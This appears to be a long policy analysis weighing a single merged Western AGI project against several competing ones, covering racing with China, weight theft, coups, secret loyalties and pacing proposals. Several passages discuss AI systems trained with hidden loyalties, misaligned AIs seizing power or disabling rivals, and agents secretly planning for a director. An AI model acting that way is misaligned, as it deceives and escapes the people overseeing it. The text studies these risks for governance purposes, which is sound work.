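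The merger's purpose could matter, because a project that a government set up to make AI safe would alarm China less than one set up to win. Hadshar accepted this but thought the second kind much more likely, because there was already so much talk of beating China. The US government has since made its aim clearer. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the president's instruction to the task force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Trump has also called warnings about AI a hoax.

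A project with that mandate might be unable to use its lead. Forethought warns that when a government has justified a merger by the need to beat China, its officials will find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even if the merger has put them further ahead. Suppose a merger lengthens the lead from seven months to twelve, and the government would have paused for half of the shorter lead, or three and a half months. To pause for as long after the merger, it must use at least 29 per cent of the longer lead. If it is willing to use only a quarter, it will pause for just three months, and AGI will also have arrived sooner.

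### Protecting one project or several

American companies are not yet well protected. A former member of Anthropic's security team argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that they are not on track to keep out the most capable states, though he thinks the problem can be solved. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend, more money to defend them, and probably the government's best security people.

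Scher gave an example of how having more targets can make theft more likely. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three projects, its chance against each might fall to 33 per cent, because it has to divide its effort and each is a less attractive target. The chance that it succeeds at least once is still 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. For three projects to be as safe as one, the thief's chance against each would have to be below 21 per cent. Scher added that companies differ in how seriously they take security, so a thief can choose the most careless. This matters most when the companies are about equally advanced, because their models are then about equally useful to the thief.

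Hadshar asked whether several projects could be safe enough, without disputing that one would probably be safer. She expected that the US government could secure two to five projects to level 4 on the scale mentioned earlier, and maybe to level 5, the highest. The same formula shows why the level of security matters.

| Chance of theft from each project | At least one theft, one project | At least one theft, three projects |
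|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 33% | 33% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% |

Going from three projects to one lowers the risk of theft by only a few percentage points if security is excellent. If security is poor, the reduction is large, though theft remains likely. The formula holds only if the thefts are independent. If all three projects shared a weakness, a thief who got into one could get into all of them, and the risk would be closer to that of a single project.

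Others in the discussion were less confident that the government could protect several projects. One said that a country's security is only as good as that of its weakest project, and that more projects would mean more people who could talk or spy. Hadshar answered that a single project might employ more people. If three companies have 100 employees each and the government replaces them with a national effort of 1,000, more than three times as many people could leak secrets. This assumes that the government would expand the workforce as well as merge the companies, which a government in a race probably would.

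A merged project is also a more valuable target, because a thief could get the best methods of, say, three companies instead of just one company's. Forethought expects it to face more serious attacks, and sooner, leaving less time to build defences. One critic thought this comparison unfair because it assumes the merged project is more capable than the separate ones. At the same level of capability, he argued, thieves have the same incentive and the merged project has better security. Davidson again replied that the merger itself would make China try harder. Another commenter pointed out that early theft may do little harm, because the stolen models would still be weak. Hadshar accepted this but doubted that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous.

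The effect of a merger on theft depends on who the thief is. Criminal groups have limited skill, so better defences may stop them from stealing the weights, however much they want them. China has more skill, and an American merger would give it more reason to steal them. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to keep it from China. If a merger did stop China from stealing the weights, the American lead would be more secure and the pressure to race would probably fall.

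Whether a merger reduces racing and theft depends on how well the government carries it out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a central project without enough caution and security could damage national security. If the government has the staff to protect several companies well, it can get most of the security benefit without merging them. The case for a merger is much stronger if it has enough good people for only one site. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on how many such people it has.

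### Whether a merger is inevitable

Some people support a merger now because they expect one anyway and would rather plan it carefully than have it forced on them in a crisis. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this would be sensible if a merger were certain, but they don't think it is.

One reason to expect a merger is that training costs keep rising, until perhaps only one project can afford them. Forethought replies that this points to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. In general, if total revenue is R and each project spends C on training, the revenue can support R/C projects. Rising costs don't reduce that number as long as revenue grows as fast, and AI 2027 projects that both will grow about threefold a year. Competition law also discourages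 monopoly.

The rule is too generous, because two competitors usually earn less in total than a monopolist would. Suppose a monopolist could earn 2.5 times its training cost. Two projects splitting that revenue would each earn 1.25 times their cost. But if they undercut each other and total revenue falls by 30 per cent, each earns 0.875 times its cost and loses money. One commenter on the note observed that competition between comparable models had already pushed prices down to about the cost of running them. So the projects' combined revenue, after price cuts and running costs, has to be more than twice one project's training cost, which is a much harder test.

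A merger could also come about if one project automates its own research and pulls so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Hadshar and Davidson take this possibility seriously but think governments could prevent it. They suggest outside oversight of the leader, cheap customer access to models nearly as good as its best, and a requirement that it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grows 9- to 30-fold a year, that requirement would keep buyers within about eight to thirteen months of the leader. It would also give thieves more places to look for those weights and leave a cautious leader less time to pause. The government would have to impose the requirement before the leader became too powerful to regulate.

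The government might also step in for reasons of national security. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials would become frightened and start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Forethought answers that governments can be heavily involved without merging projects, as when they buy weapons from several competing manufacturers. So far, Washington's accord and task force are closer to this than to a merger. But the period Aschenbrenner predicted has a year left, and if China seemed to be catching up, officials could argue that the task force needed a merger to do its job of keeping America ahead.

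In that case the government might be able to act quickly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. The president might use it to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders, but only one project would be left. Experts disagree about whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

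## What one project does to power and to the cost of error

Even if a merger ended racing and kept thieves out, it would leave one organisation in charge of the most capable AI in the West, which is Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to it in Forethought's note. The project would have no Western competitors, everybody else would have worse AI, and the project and the government would grow closer.

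### How a merger concentrates power

An AI company's competitors are often best placed to expose its misconduct. They have the expertise to notice if its models favour their maker, and a commercial reason to publicise it. Customers can then switch to another company. A single project would have more staff, chips and money than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outsiders would know enough to catch it misbehaving.

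Without competitors, the project could also keep its best system to itself and sell everyone else an older one. If capability doubles every four months, a company that sells models three months behind its internal ones has systems about 1.7 times as capable as its customers'. A monopolist that waits a year to sell them has systems eight times as capable. This gap would matter little for chatbots but a great deal for an AI that could run a company or plan an election campaign.

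A single project would have closer ties with the government partly because officials have limited time. A president can follow one project much more closely than five. The project could also draw on the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other. The government would be unlikely to prosecute the company, or the company to sue the government, if the same few people directed both.

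A merger adds less to the concentration of power if power would concentrate anyway, for example because one of the separate companies was about to pull far ahead of the others. Careful design could also limit the project's authority, but Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that looked nearly strong enough. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. A monopolist's customers cannot leave for a rival if it treats them badly, so it suffers for breaking a rule only if somebody can still enforce that rule.

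Their verdict also depends on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. They put the risk from misalignment below 10 per cent, and say that many people put it higher. Those people could reach a different verdict even if they agreed about what a merger would do. Suppose that a merger would cut this risk by a fifth, and that such a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a permanent dictatorship. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, the merger removes two percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than four points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk starts at 60 per cent, the merger removes twelve points, so it is worthwhile if it adds less than 24.

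### Coups that need fewer people

Anyone who seizes a country today needs many others to cooperate. Soldiers must obey, officials must turn up for work, and taxpayers must keep producing, and each group can refuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson argues that AI would remove much of this protection, because a country would no longer need healthy and empowered citizens to be competitive. He adds that military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception in history.

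In its 2025 note on AI-enabled coups, Forethought explains why merging AGI projects into one would make a coup easier. Plotters inside the project would have sole access to the best systems and would face fewer independent centres of power. They could also more easily make the project's AI secretly loyal to them, because few outsiders would have the skill to detect it.

An AI has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to advance a particular person's, company's or state's interests without telling its users or auditors. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train small versions of these loyalties into open-weight models without being noticed by testers who see only the models' answers. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes how xAI's Grok 4, in July 2025, consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some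 politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, so it isn't evidence of a plot, but it shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its maker planning or announcing it.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies company executives and foreign states as the most worrying potential sources of secret loyalties, executives because they have access to the training process and can get around monitoring. According to the essay, the danger will probably become serious once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because a secretly loyal system could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

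Having several companies helps a government check a model it suspects, because it can give the same task to other companies' models and look for discrepancies. Suppose, for illustration, that a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting any given project's AI. With three projects and independent attempts, the chance that at least one model is corrupt is 27 per cent, but the chance that all three are is only 0.1 per cent. With one project, the chance of corruption is 10 per cent, and there is no clean model to compare a corrupt one with. More projects therefore make a secret loyalty more likely to exist somewhere but much harder to hide. For this reason, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several vendors.

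Checking one AI model against others works only while the others are good enough to catch a corrupt one. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead. A government would then have no comparable model to use as a check, even if a dozen weaker companies were still in business.

People who attempt a coup with AI might also lose control of the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observed that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take power and could not easily use other people to check them. If the systems were misaligned, they could seize power for themselves. A single project may therefore carry more risk of AI takeover than we would infer from its safety record, because someone inside it might remove the safeguards on purpose.

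Power could also concentrate without a coup. In Qureshi's account of an interview with Hadshar, elections might continue but stop mattering, because courts, legislatures and other checks evolved to deal with people working at human speed, and a small group with a vast AI workforce could act faster than they could respond. This is a weaker argument against merging, since the heads of three companies could act faster than the courts as easily as the head of one, and might gain more by cooperating than by restraining each other.

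### Taking power without asking

Some critics would object to a single project even if everyone could be sure its leaders would use their power well, because every other government, company and person would suddenly have lost control over their own future without agreeing to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination explains this objection. A slave with a kind master isn't free, because the kindness depends on the master's will. A benevolent AGI project would put the rest of the world in a similar position.

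On this view, a company can acceptably gain influence by selling things that people choose to buy, and a movement can do so by persuading people to share its values, because people can refuse both. A large coalition of countries would have a better claim to influence than one company or one state, but its citizens would need a real say in what it did, which would be hard to arrange if AI went from human level to superintelligence within months.

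Most people behave well partly because they depend on others who can object or refuse to help. Someone who no longer needs anybody is free of that pressure, and a project that might end up ruling the world would attract people who want to rule it. So we probably shouldn't assume that the leaders would use their power well, even if they start out decent.

But a race also goes ahead without the public's permission. If competing projects make a catastrophe likely, anyone who could prevent it by taking control but chooses not to has also made a decision for everyone. Suppose that five projects would together run a 20 per cent risk of killing everybody, and a single project would run a 10 per cent risk. Keeping all five would then add ten percentage points to the risk faced by eight billion people, most of whom have no influence over any of the projects. Rendall and colleagues similarly describe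 the danger between the United States and China as a race that all humanity could lose.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks concentrating power is always wrong, but a much weaker justification for any particular project that wants the power. The people estimating the 20 and the 10 per cent would often be those who stood to take over, so they would be judging their own carefulness. They would also have to show that nothing milder would reduce the risk as much. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger of racing very seriously, want Washington to work on safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race.

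### Five systems or one

A single project may not be the safer choice, even for someone who cares only about misaligned AI. If its approach to alignment is wrong, nobody else is trying a different one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If there are many systems, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think having many systems is better because people would have powerful advocates. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

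If five independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance of producing an aligned system, the chance that at least one system is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, but the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.1⁵, which is above 99.9 per cent. The chance of a good outcome therefore depends on how many aligned systems humanity needs. The table shows this chance under different requirements, and adds a more hopeful case in which each system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned.

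| | Each aligned with 10% probability | Each aligned with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | 80% |
| Five projects, one aligned system is enough | 41% | over 99.9% |
| Five projects, at least two must be aligned | 8% | 99% |
| Five projects, at least three must be aligned | 0.9% | 94% |
| Five projects, all must be aligned | 0.001% | 33% |

If each project has a 10 per cent chance of aligning its system, five projects are better than one only if a single aligned system can protect everybody from four misaligned ones. If protection requires at least two aligned systems, one project is slightly better. At 80 per cent, five projects are better unless protection requires at least four aligned systems. Independent projects are therefore most clearly useful when alignment usually works and the aligned systems can contain an occasional failure. Their benefit is more doubtful when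 alignment usually fails, as it does in the thought experiment.

The number of aligned systems needed depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending. If one misaligned system can release a plague that nobody can stop, the number of aligned ones hardly matters. If defence is easier, a few aligned systems might contain a misaligned one, much as societies contain criminals without making everyone honest.

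Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that, in hacking, whether attack or defence has the advantage may depend on the amount of effort. Suppose a computer system has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a 10 per cent chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found, so the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the defender finds nine of the ten, the attack succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. An aligned AI with plenty of time and computing power might therefore protect the world's computers, but one that arrived at the same time as its misaligned rivals might not do so in time.

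#### When projects fail together

The table assumes that the five projects succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely. AI companies train their models in similar ways, hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so their approaches often share the same faults. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a more fundamental reason, which is that every company faces the same underlying difficulty of alignment. If alignment is very easy, they will all succeed, and if it is extremely hard, they will all fail. Some would succeed while others fail only if the difficulty is somewhere in between.

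Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 6 per cent chance that alignment is easy and every project succeeds, a 74 per cent chance that it is too hard for anybody, and a 20 per cent chance that it is in between and each project has a one-in-five chance. A single project then has a 10 per cent chance overall. The chance that at least one of five projects succeeds is 19 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if each had an independent 10 per cent chance. The chance that all five succeed is 6 per cent, compared with almost zero if they were independent. Shared methods therefore weaken the argument for having five projects if one aligned system is enough, and weaken the argument against them if all five must be aligned.

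A merger might also give researchers more time, which could raise a single project's chance of success above 10 per cent. If one aligned system is enough, the project would need a 41 per cent chance to match five independent projects, but only 19 per cent to match five that tend to fail together. If racing halves the chance of alignment, one careful project would have a 20 per cent chance, making it about as safe as five reckless projects that tend to fail together. This comparison does not account for what the project's owners might do with their power.

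A single project could recover some of the benefit of having more companies by trying several approaches at once. But its managers would decide which approach to trust. If they overlooked a fault, outsiders might have neither the access nor a comparable system of their own to discover it.

### Whether one AI or many will dominate

All of this assumes that five projects would produce five powerful systems. If the first superintelligence disables the others, five companies may still lead to one AI, and the only difference from having a single project is that nobody chose in advance which company would build it. In 2026 people still disagreed about how likely this is.

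Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple test. The first AGI will dominate if

A < L + D,

where A is the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, L is how far the second AGI is behind it, and D is the time the second needs to prepare its defence. If the second is 50 days behind and needs 30 days to defend itself, the first wins if it can attack within 80 days. In one of their examples, somebody who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, arrives at a probability of at least 92 per cent that one AI will dominate. In another, the attack takes twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as the defence, and the probability is about 0.3 per cent. The model is useful for locating the disagreement, but it can't settle it, because nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need to cripple another.

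People who expect one dominant AI usually think progress will accelerate so sharply that a small lead becomes a huge one, while those who expect many competing AIs think improvement will have diminishing returns and run into physical limits. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader four months ahead has time for only about one generation before its rival reaches the leader's current position. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI doesn't yet contribute enough to its own development to sustain acceleration, which fits the second view for now.

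Weaker systems could also join forces. If the leading AI controls 40 per cent of the world's computing power and two others control 30 per cent each, it might defeat either of them alone but not both together. The two would have good reason to cooperate until they had stopped the leader. This kind of balance can last a long time, provided no system grows too fast for its rivals to form an alliance.

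Strong computer defences make it harder for a misaligned AI to disable its competitors, but also for an aligned AI to disable a misaligned one. So when defences are strong enough for several systems to survive, one aligned system may not be enough.

### The risks of living among many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a war between AI systems, even if many of them were aligned. They still think many systems would be safer than one unless persistent conflict is likely, in which case they say a one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer.

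A small risk repeated every year can eventually exceed a larger risk taken once. Suppose a world with many AIs is safe except for a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that destroys humanity. People would be more likely to survive 200 years in that world than to survive a single AI with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. But if the single AI had an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, the world with many would become the more dangerous choice after about 22 years, or in less than five years if the yearly risk of war were 5 per cent. Someone who is fairly optimistic about alignment should therefore worry more about conflict.

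*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions that the systems might also cooperate with each other against people, and that people might fight over the systems. A faction that fears that its rivals will use an AGI against it may try to capture that AGI or build its own. It might promise the AGI rewards for loyalty, which would give a fairly well-aligned system a reason to act against other people. The paper's formal results cover only one AGI and one united human authority, so these are suggestions rather than findings.

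Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about rivalry. He assumes that a superintelligence cares nothing for people and wants whatever they produce. If people can move from one superintelligence's territory to another's, a system that steals too much loses future income, so competition limits the theft. If there is only one system, a patient one, which Thompson calls a rational autocrat, will still leave people something because they will then produce more for it to take later.

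Suppose people would produce 100 a year if they kept everything, and their output falls in proportion to the share they expect to lose. A superintelligence gets the most each year by taking half, in which case people produce 50 and it collects 25. If it seized the whole 50 once, people would stop working for it and it would get nothing afterwards. It therefore does better by taking half each year if it is patient enough to value next year's income at more than half of this year's.

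In Thompson's model, people are worse off under a monopoly than under competition, and worse off still if the monopolist is impatient. The model is therefore a reason to prefer several superintelligences, even if all of them are misaligned. A superintelligence with no interest in the future might still pay people in advance, because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. Thompson expects the worst outcome only if people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and it doesn't care about the future.

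His argument depends on people producing something that a superintelligence can't get more cheaply without them. If its own machines could make 60 a year from the same land, it would do better to take the land than to collect 25 from the inhabitants. Competition wouldn't protect the inhabitants, since every rival would make the same calculation. The argument is therefore most convincing while AI is powerful but still depends on human labour.

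People could also lose their influence gradually, without war or theft. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year, while the other spends part of its gains on helping people and grows by only 90 per cent a year. After 14 years the helpful system has about half as much as the other, and after 45 years about a tenth, even though nobody has attacked it and its values haven't changed. If AI systems can also change their own goals or design their successors, the pressure to keep up might make the helpful ones less helpful.

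Even AI systems that faithfully obey their owners could leave most people with little influence. Each company might replace its staff to keep up with competitors, and each government might come to depend on taxes from AI instead of from workers. By Davidson's reasoning about coups, states would then have less need to keep their citizens healthy and empowered, however many projects there were. A common rule could prevent some of this, for instance by requiring every AI system to contribute the same share of its gains to people, so that none fell behind by sharing. But somebody would have to enforce the rule on all of them, including the strongest.

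## What kind of single project, and what could replace it

A single project would also need an enforcer it had to obey, and whether it had one would depend largely on who ran it.

### Four forms of a single project

| | Who controls it | Who could stop it | Who gets access | How rivals might respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private monopoly | Executives and investors | Its home government | Paying customers, on the company's terms | Foreign governments back their own companies |
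| National project | The head of government | Courts and legislators at home, if they still can | The government first | Foreign states build their own, steal or sabotage |
| US-led coalition | Washington, with allies sharing the biggest decisions | Several member governments | Members, then countries that accept its rules | China joins or races alone |
| Worldwide body | The major powers together | Possibly any power with a veto | In principle, every country | Only secret projects continue |

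A private monopoly is probably easier to restrain at first than a national project, which has no government above it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. A coalition would put more limits on any one country than a purely American project would, and it might have a longer lead because its members would pool their resources. But it would be more bureaucratic, and more governments would have to keep its secrets. A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought considers it less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council.

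A deadlock among members stops a project that needs a vote before each larger training run, but it lets training continue if the project needs a vote to stop. People who want more time for alignment work should therefore consider whether a veto would stop training or let it continue, as well as who holds one.

### The Intelsat model

Forethought's model for the coalition is Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise own a monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated for the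 best terms they could get.

Under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also required 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so the United States needed some European support. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. Permanent agreements then capped the American share at 40 per cent from 1973.

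An "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they are essential to making chips. Taiwan is too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train frontier systems outside the project without its approval. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier systems would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

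#### Who would win a vote

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would follow equity, except that only countries could vote. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

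The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same note, leaves out the founders' consent. Without it, the United States could be able to decide everything alone. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would be nearly 15 percentage points short of passing a major decision. But if the 23 per cent is still unsold, or companies have bought it, and those shares don't count, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is just enough.

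Major decisions in the draft include which company builds the AGI, what values it may have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. Starting a training run is not a major decision, so the US government would set the pace of training, but it would have to follow a scaling policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

The allies would also have physical ways to stop the project. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought admits that Washington might not accept the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. If the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them all, the project would lose less than eight months' growth in computing power, assuming that it triples each year, as earlier.

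The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the key among its members, possibly using Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each member knows one other point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and find the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. With a more complicated curve, unlocking the weights could require any group of at least six of nine members. This protects the weights only in storage. Somebody has to unlock them to run or improve the model, and a government that controlled the building could try to copy them then.

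#### More speed in exchange for more control

Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at crucial points. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but expects far more safety work to be possible once AI systems can do the research. Like any speed-up, this is worthwhile only if the project uses much of its lead to pause, and there is no guarantee of that in a coalition whose largest member can set the pace by itself.

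Like Intelsat, the project would start with interim rules. The draft treaty calls for permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The United States gave up much of its power over Intelsat on schedule, but a communications network could not have helped it resist its allies. A government that had controlled AGI for five years might no longer need its allies' cooperation.

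Forethought itself doubts much of this, and worries about bad decisions, bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) describes most of the work as unfinished research that its authors don't plan to continue. A footnote to the proposal says its author has become more hesitant since first writing it, because an explosion in AI software now seems more likely to be fairly mild and ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for any single project, since a mild explosion makes a runaway leader less likely and commercial incentives work without a merger.

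Allies could also try to build AGI without the United States. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their resources, including the first stage of training. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from such countries or work in them. But many of them may work for American companies now, and the countries would need much more money to keep up with the leading developers. The project might be most useful as a bargaining tool, because the United States would have more reason to share control with allies that had an alternative.

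### One trainer and many sellers

A more limited proposal, from the debate over merging Western projects, would centralise only the first and largest stage of training. One body would train the base models, test them for catastrophic risks and build the AI agents it needed for its own research. It could do nothing else, and outsiders would monitor it closely. More than five private companies would adapt its models, turn them into products and sell them.

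This would end the race between Western companies to train the largest base model. It would also keep any one company from setting the price of AGI for everybody or spending the profits on lobbying. But prices could still be high, because the companies would all depend on the central body for their models. Suppose adapting and running a model costs 10 per unit of use. Competition would keep the price near 10 if the models were free, but if the central body charged the companies 40 per unit, customers would pay about 50 however hard the companies competed. To prevent this, the body would have to provide its models free or at a price that somebody else sets.

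It is also hard to say where training ends and adaptation begins. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training an existing base model further, and that later stage produced most of the improvement in reasoning. If the companies could do this further training freely, they would race each other at it, but requiring the central body's approval would give that body control over much of what they sell. Sending every new model to five or more companies would also give thieves more targets.

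The main weakness is enforcement. The body would own the strongest research agents, which it could use to start an intelligence explosion, and its staff would understand them better than any inspector. An inspector might notice if the body began selling a chatbot, but would be less likely to notice its agents secretly planning on its director's behalf. The companies would have a commercial reason to watch for misconduct, but they would depend on the body for their next model and might be afraid to complain. The ban on other activities would work best if a separate agency controlled the body's computers from the start, before the body was powerful enough to resist.

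### Limiting a lead without a merger

Governments could seek some of the same benefits while leaving the companies separate. The three measures below do different jobs.

#### Approval for each large step

A central body could require every project to get permission before training a substantially larger system. This is the only one of the three measures that slows the leader down. If each approval allowed a threefold increase in effective computing power (the amount of computing combined with the efficiency of the algorithms), each company would need two or three approvals a year at the growth rates given earlier. If the body refused every company until they could explain a particular fault, none would lose its place by waiting.

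The training runs that a treaty should restrict are hard to identify by the amount of computation they use. Forethought's draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would check that the resulting system could not do much to automate AI research. If algorithms become three to ten times as efficient each year, then after one to two years a developer could get the same result with a tenth of the operations, well below the limit. The treaty lets the project change the limit, but its officials would need to know about improvements that companies keep secret.

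#### Cheap access

A government could also make the leader offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Hospitals, small firms and other governments could then do almost as much with AI as the leader could. This addresses the danger of a leader keeping its best systems for itself, but it does little about racing. The leader would still run the models on its own computers, so it could spy on its customers or cut them off. Rivals could also use their access to distill its models.

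#### Selling the weights

A stronger measure, suggested by Hadshar and Davidson, would require a company to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best ones. Buyers would then trail the seller by eight to thirteen months. Today's top companies are closer together than that, so the rule would have no effect until one of them pulled further ahead.

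The rule's advantage is that it limits the gap in capability rather than in time. If automated research raised the leader's effective computing power a thousandfold in a year, a tenfold gap would be only four months of progress. Without the rule, a follower eight months behind would have a hundredth of the leader's effective computing power. The rule therefore allows a shorter lead in months when progress is faster, which is when a lead in time is most dangerous.

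A company could get around it by jumping to a model a hundred times larger than its last, which would leave nothing in between to sell. It could also name a price no buyer could pay, so a regulator would have to set the price. Buyers would still need computers, too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A company at such a disadvantage could use the weights it bought, but would soon fall behind again and have to wait for the next sale.

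### Pacing by agreement

The alternative with the most support at the end of 2026 is coordinated pacing, in which competing developers go no faster than safety work can keep up with. Amodei proposed three steps in September, though he doesn't insist on their order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in the same way. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

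Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much weaker form of pacing, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

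Fist and colleagues describe a version that targets research directly. Governments would define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. A company that passed that point would have to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or putting existing AI to use. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm, since a government could regulate badly or concentrate power in a few companies.

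In a Townhall column, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute suggests a simpler limit. Each developer would use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve users, compared with an estimated share of less than 40 per cent now. The share left for everything else, including research, would fall from over 60 per cent to at most 25 per cent, a factor of at least 2.4. If total computing power triples every year, the amount used for research would return to its old level in about ten months and keep growing, though it would stay below what it would have been without the limit.

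Pacing had no legal force by early December. Amodei's second essay set out five elements for a law, which Mowshowitz lists as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the law.

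#### What the White House accord can enforce

In September, six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models in training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any faults. At the December meeting, the companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA.

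None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. An auditor who visits to test the controls may also see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. The accord therefore covers part of Amodei's first step and none of the other steps.

It has no formal enforcement mechanism either, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still act against a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord, because it has authority over deceptive business practices and is already investigating several AI companies. But a company could avoid that risk by promising less. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The administration's task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October,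 or around the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the deal's treatment of auditors a giant loophole. She runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

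### Why rivals may not be free to slow down together

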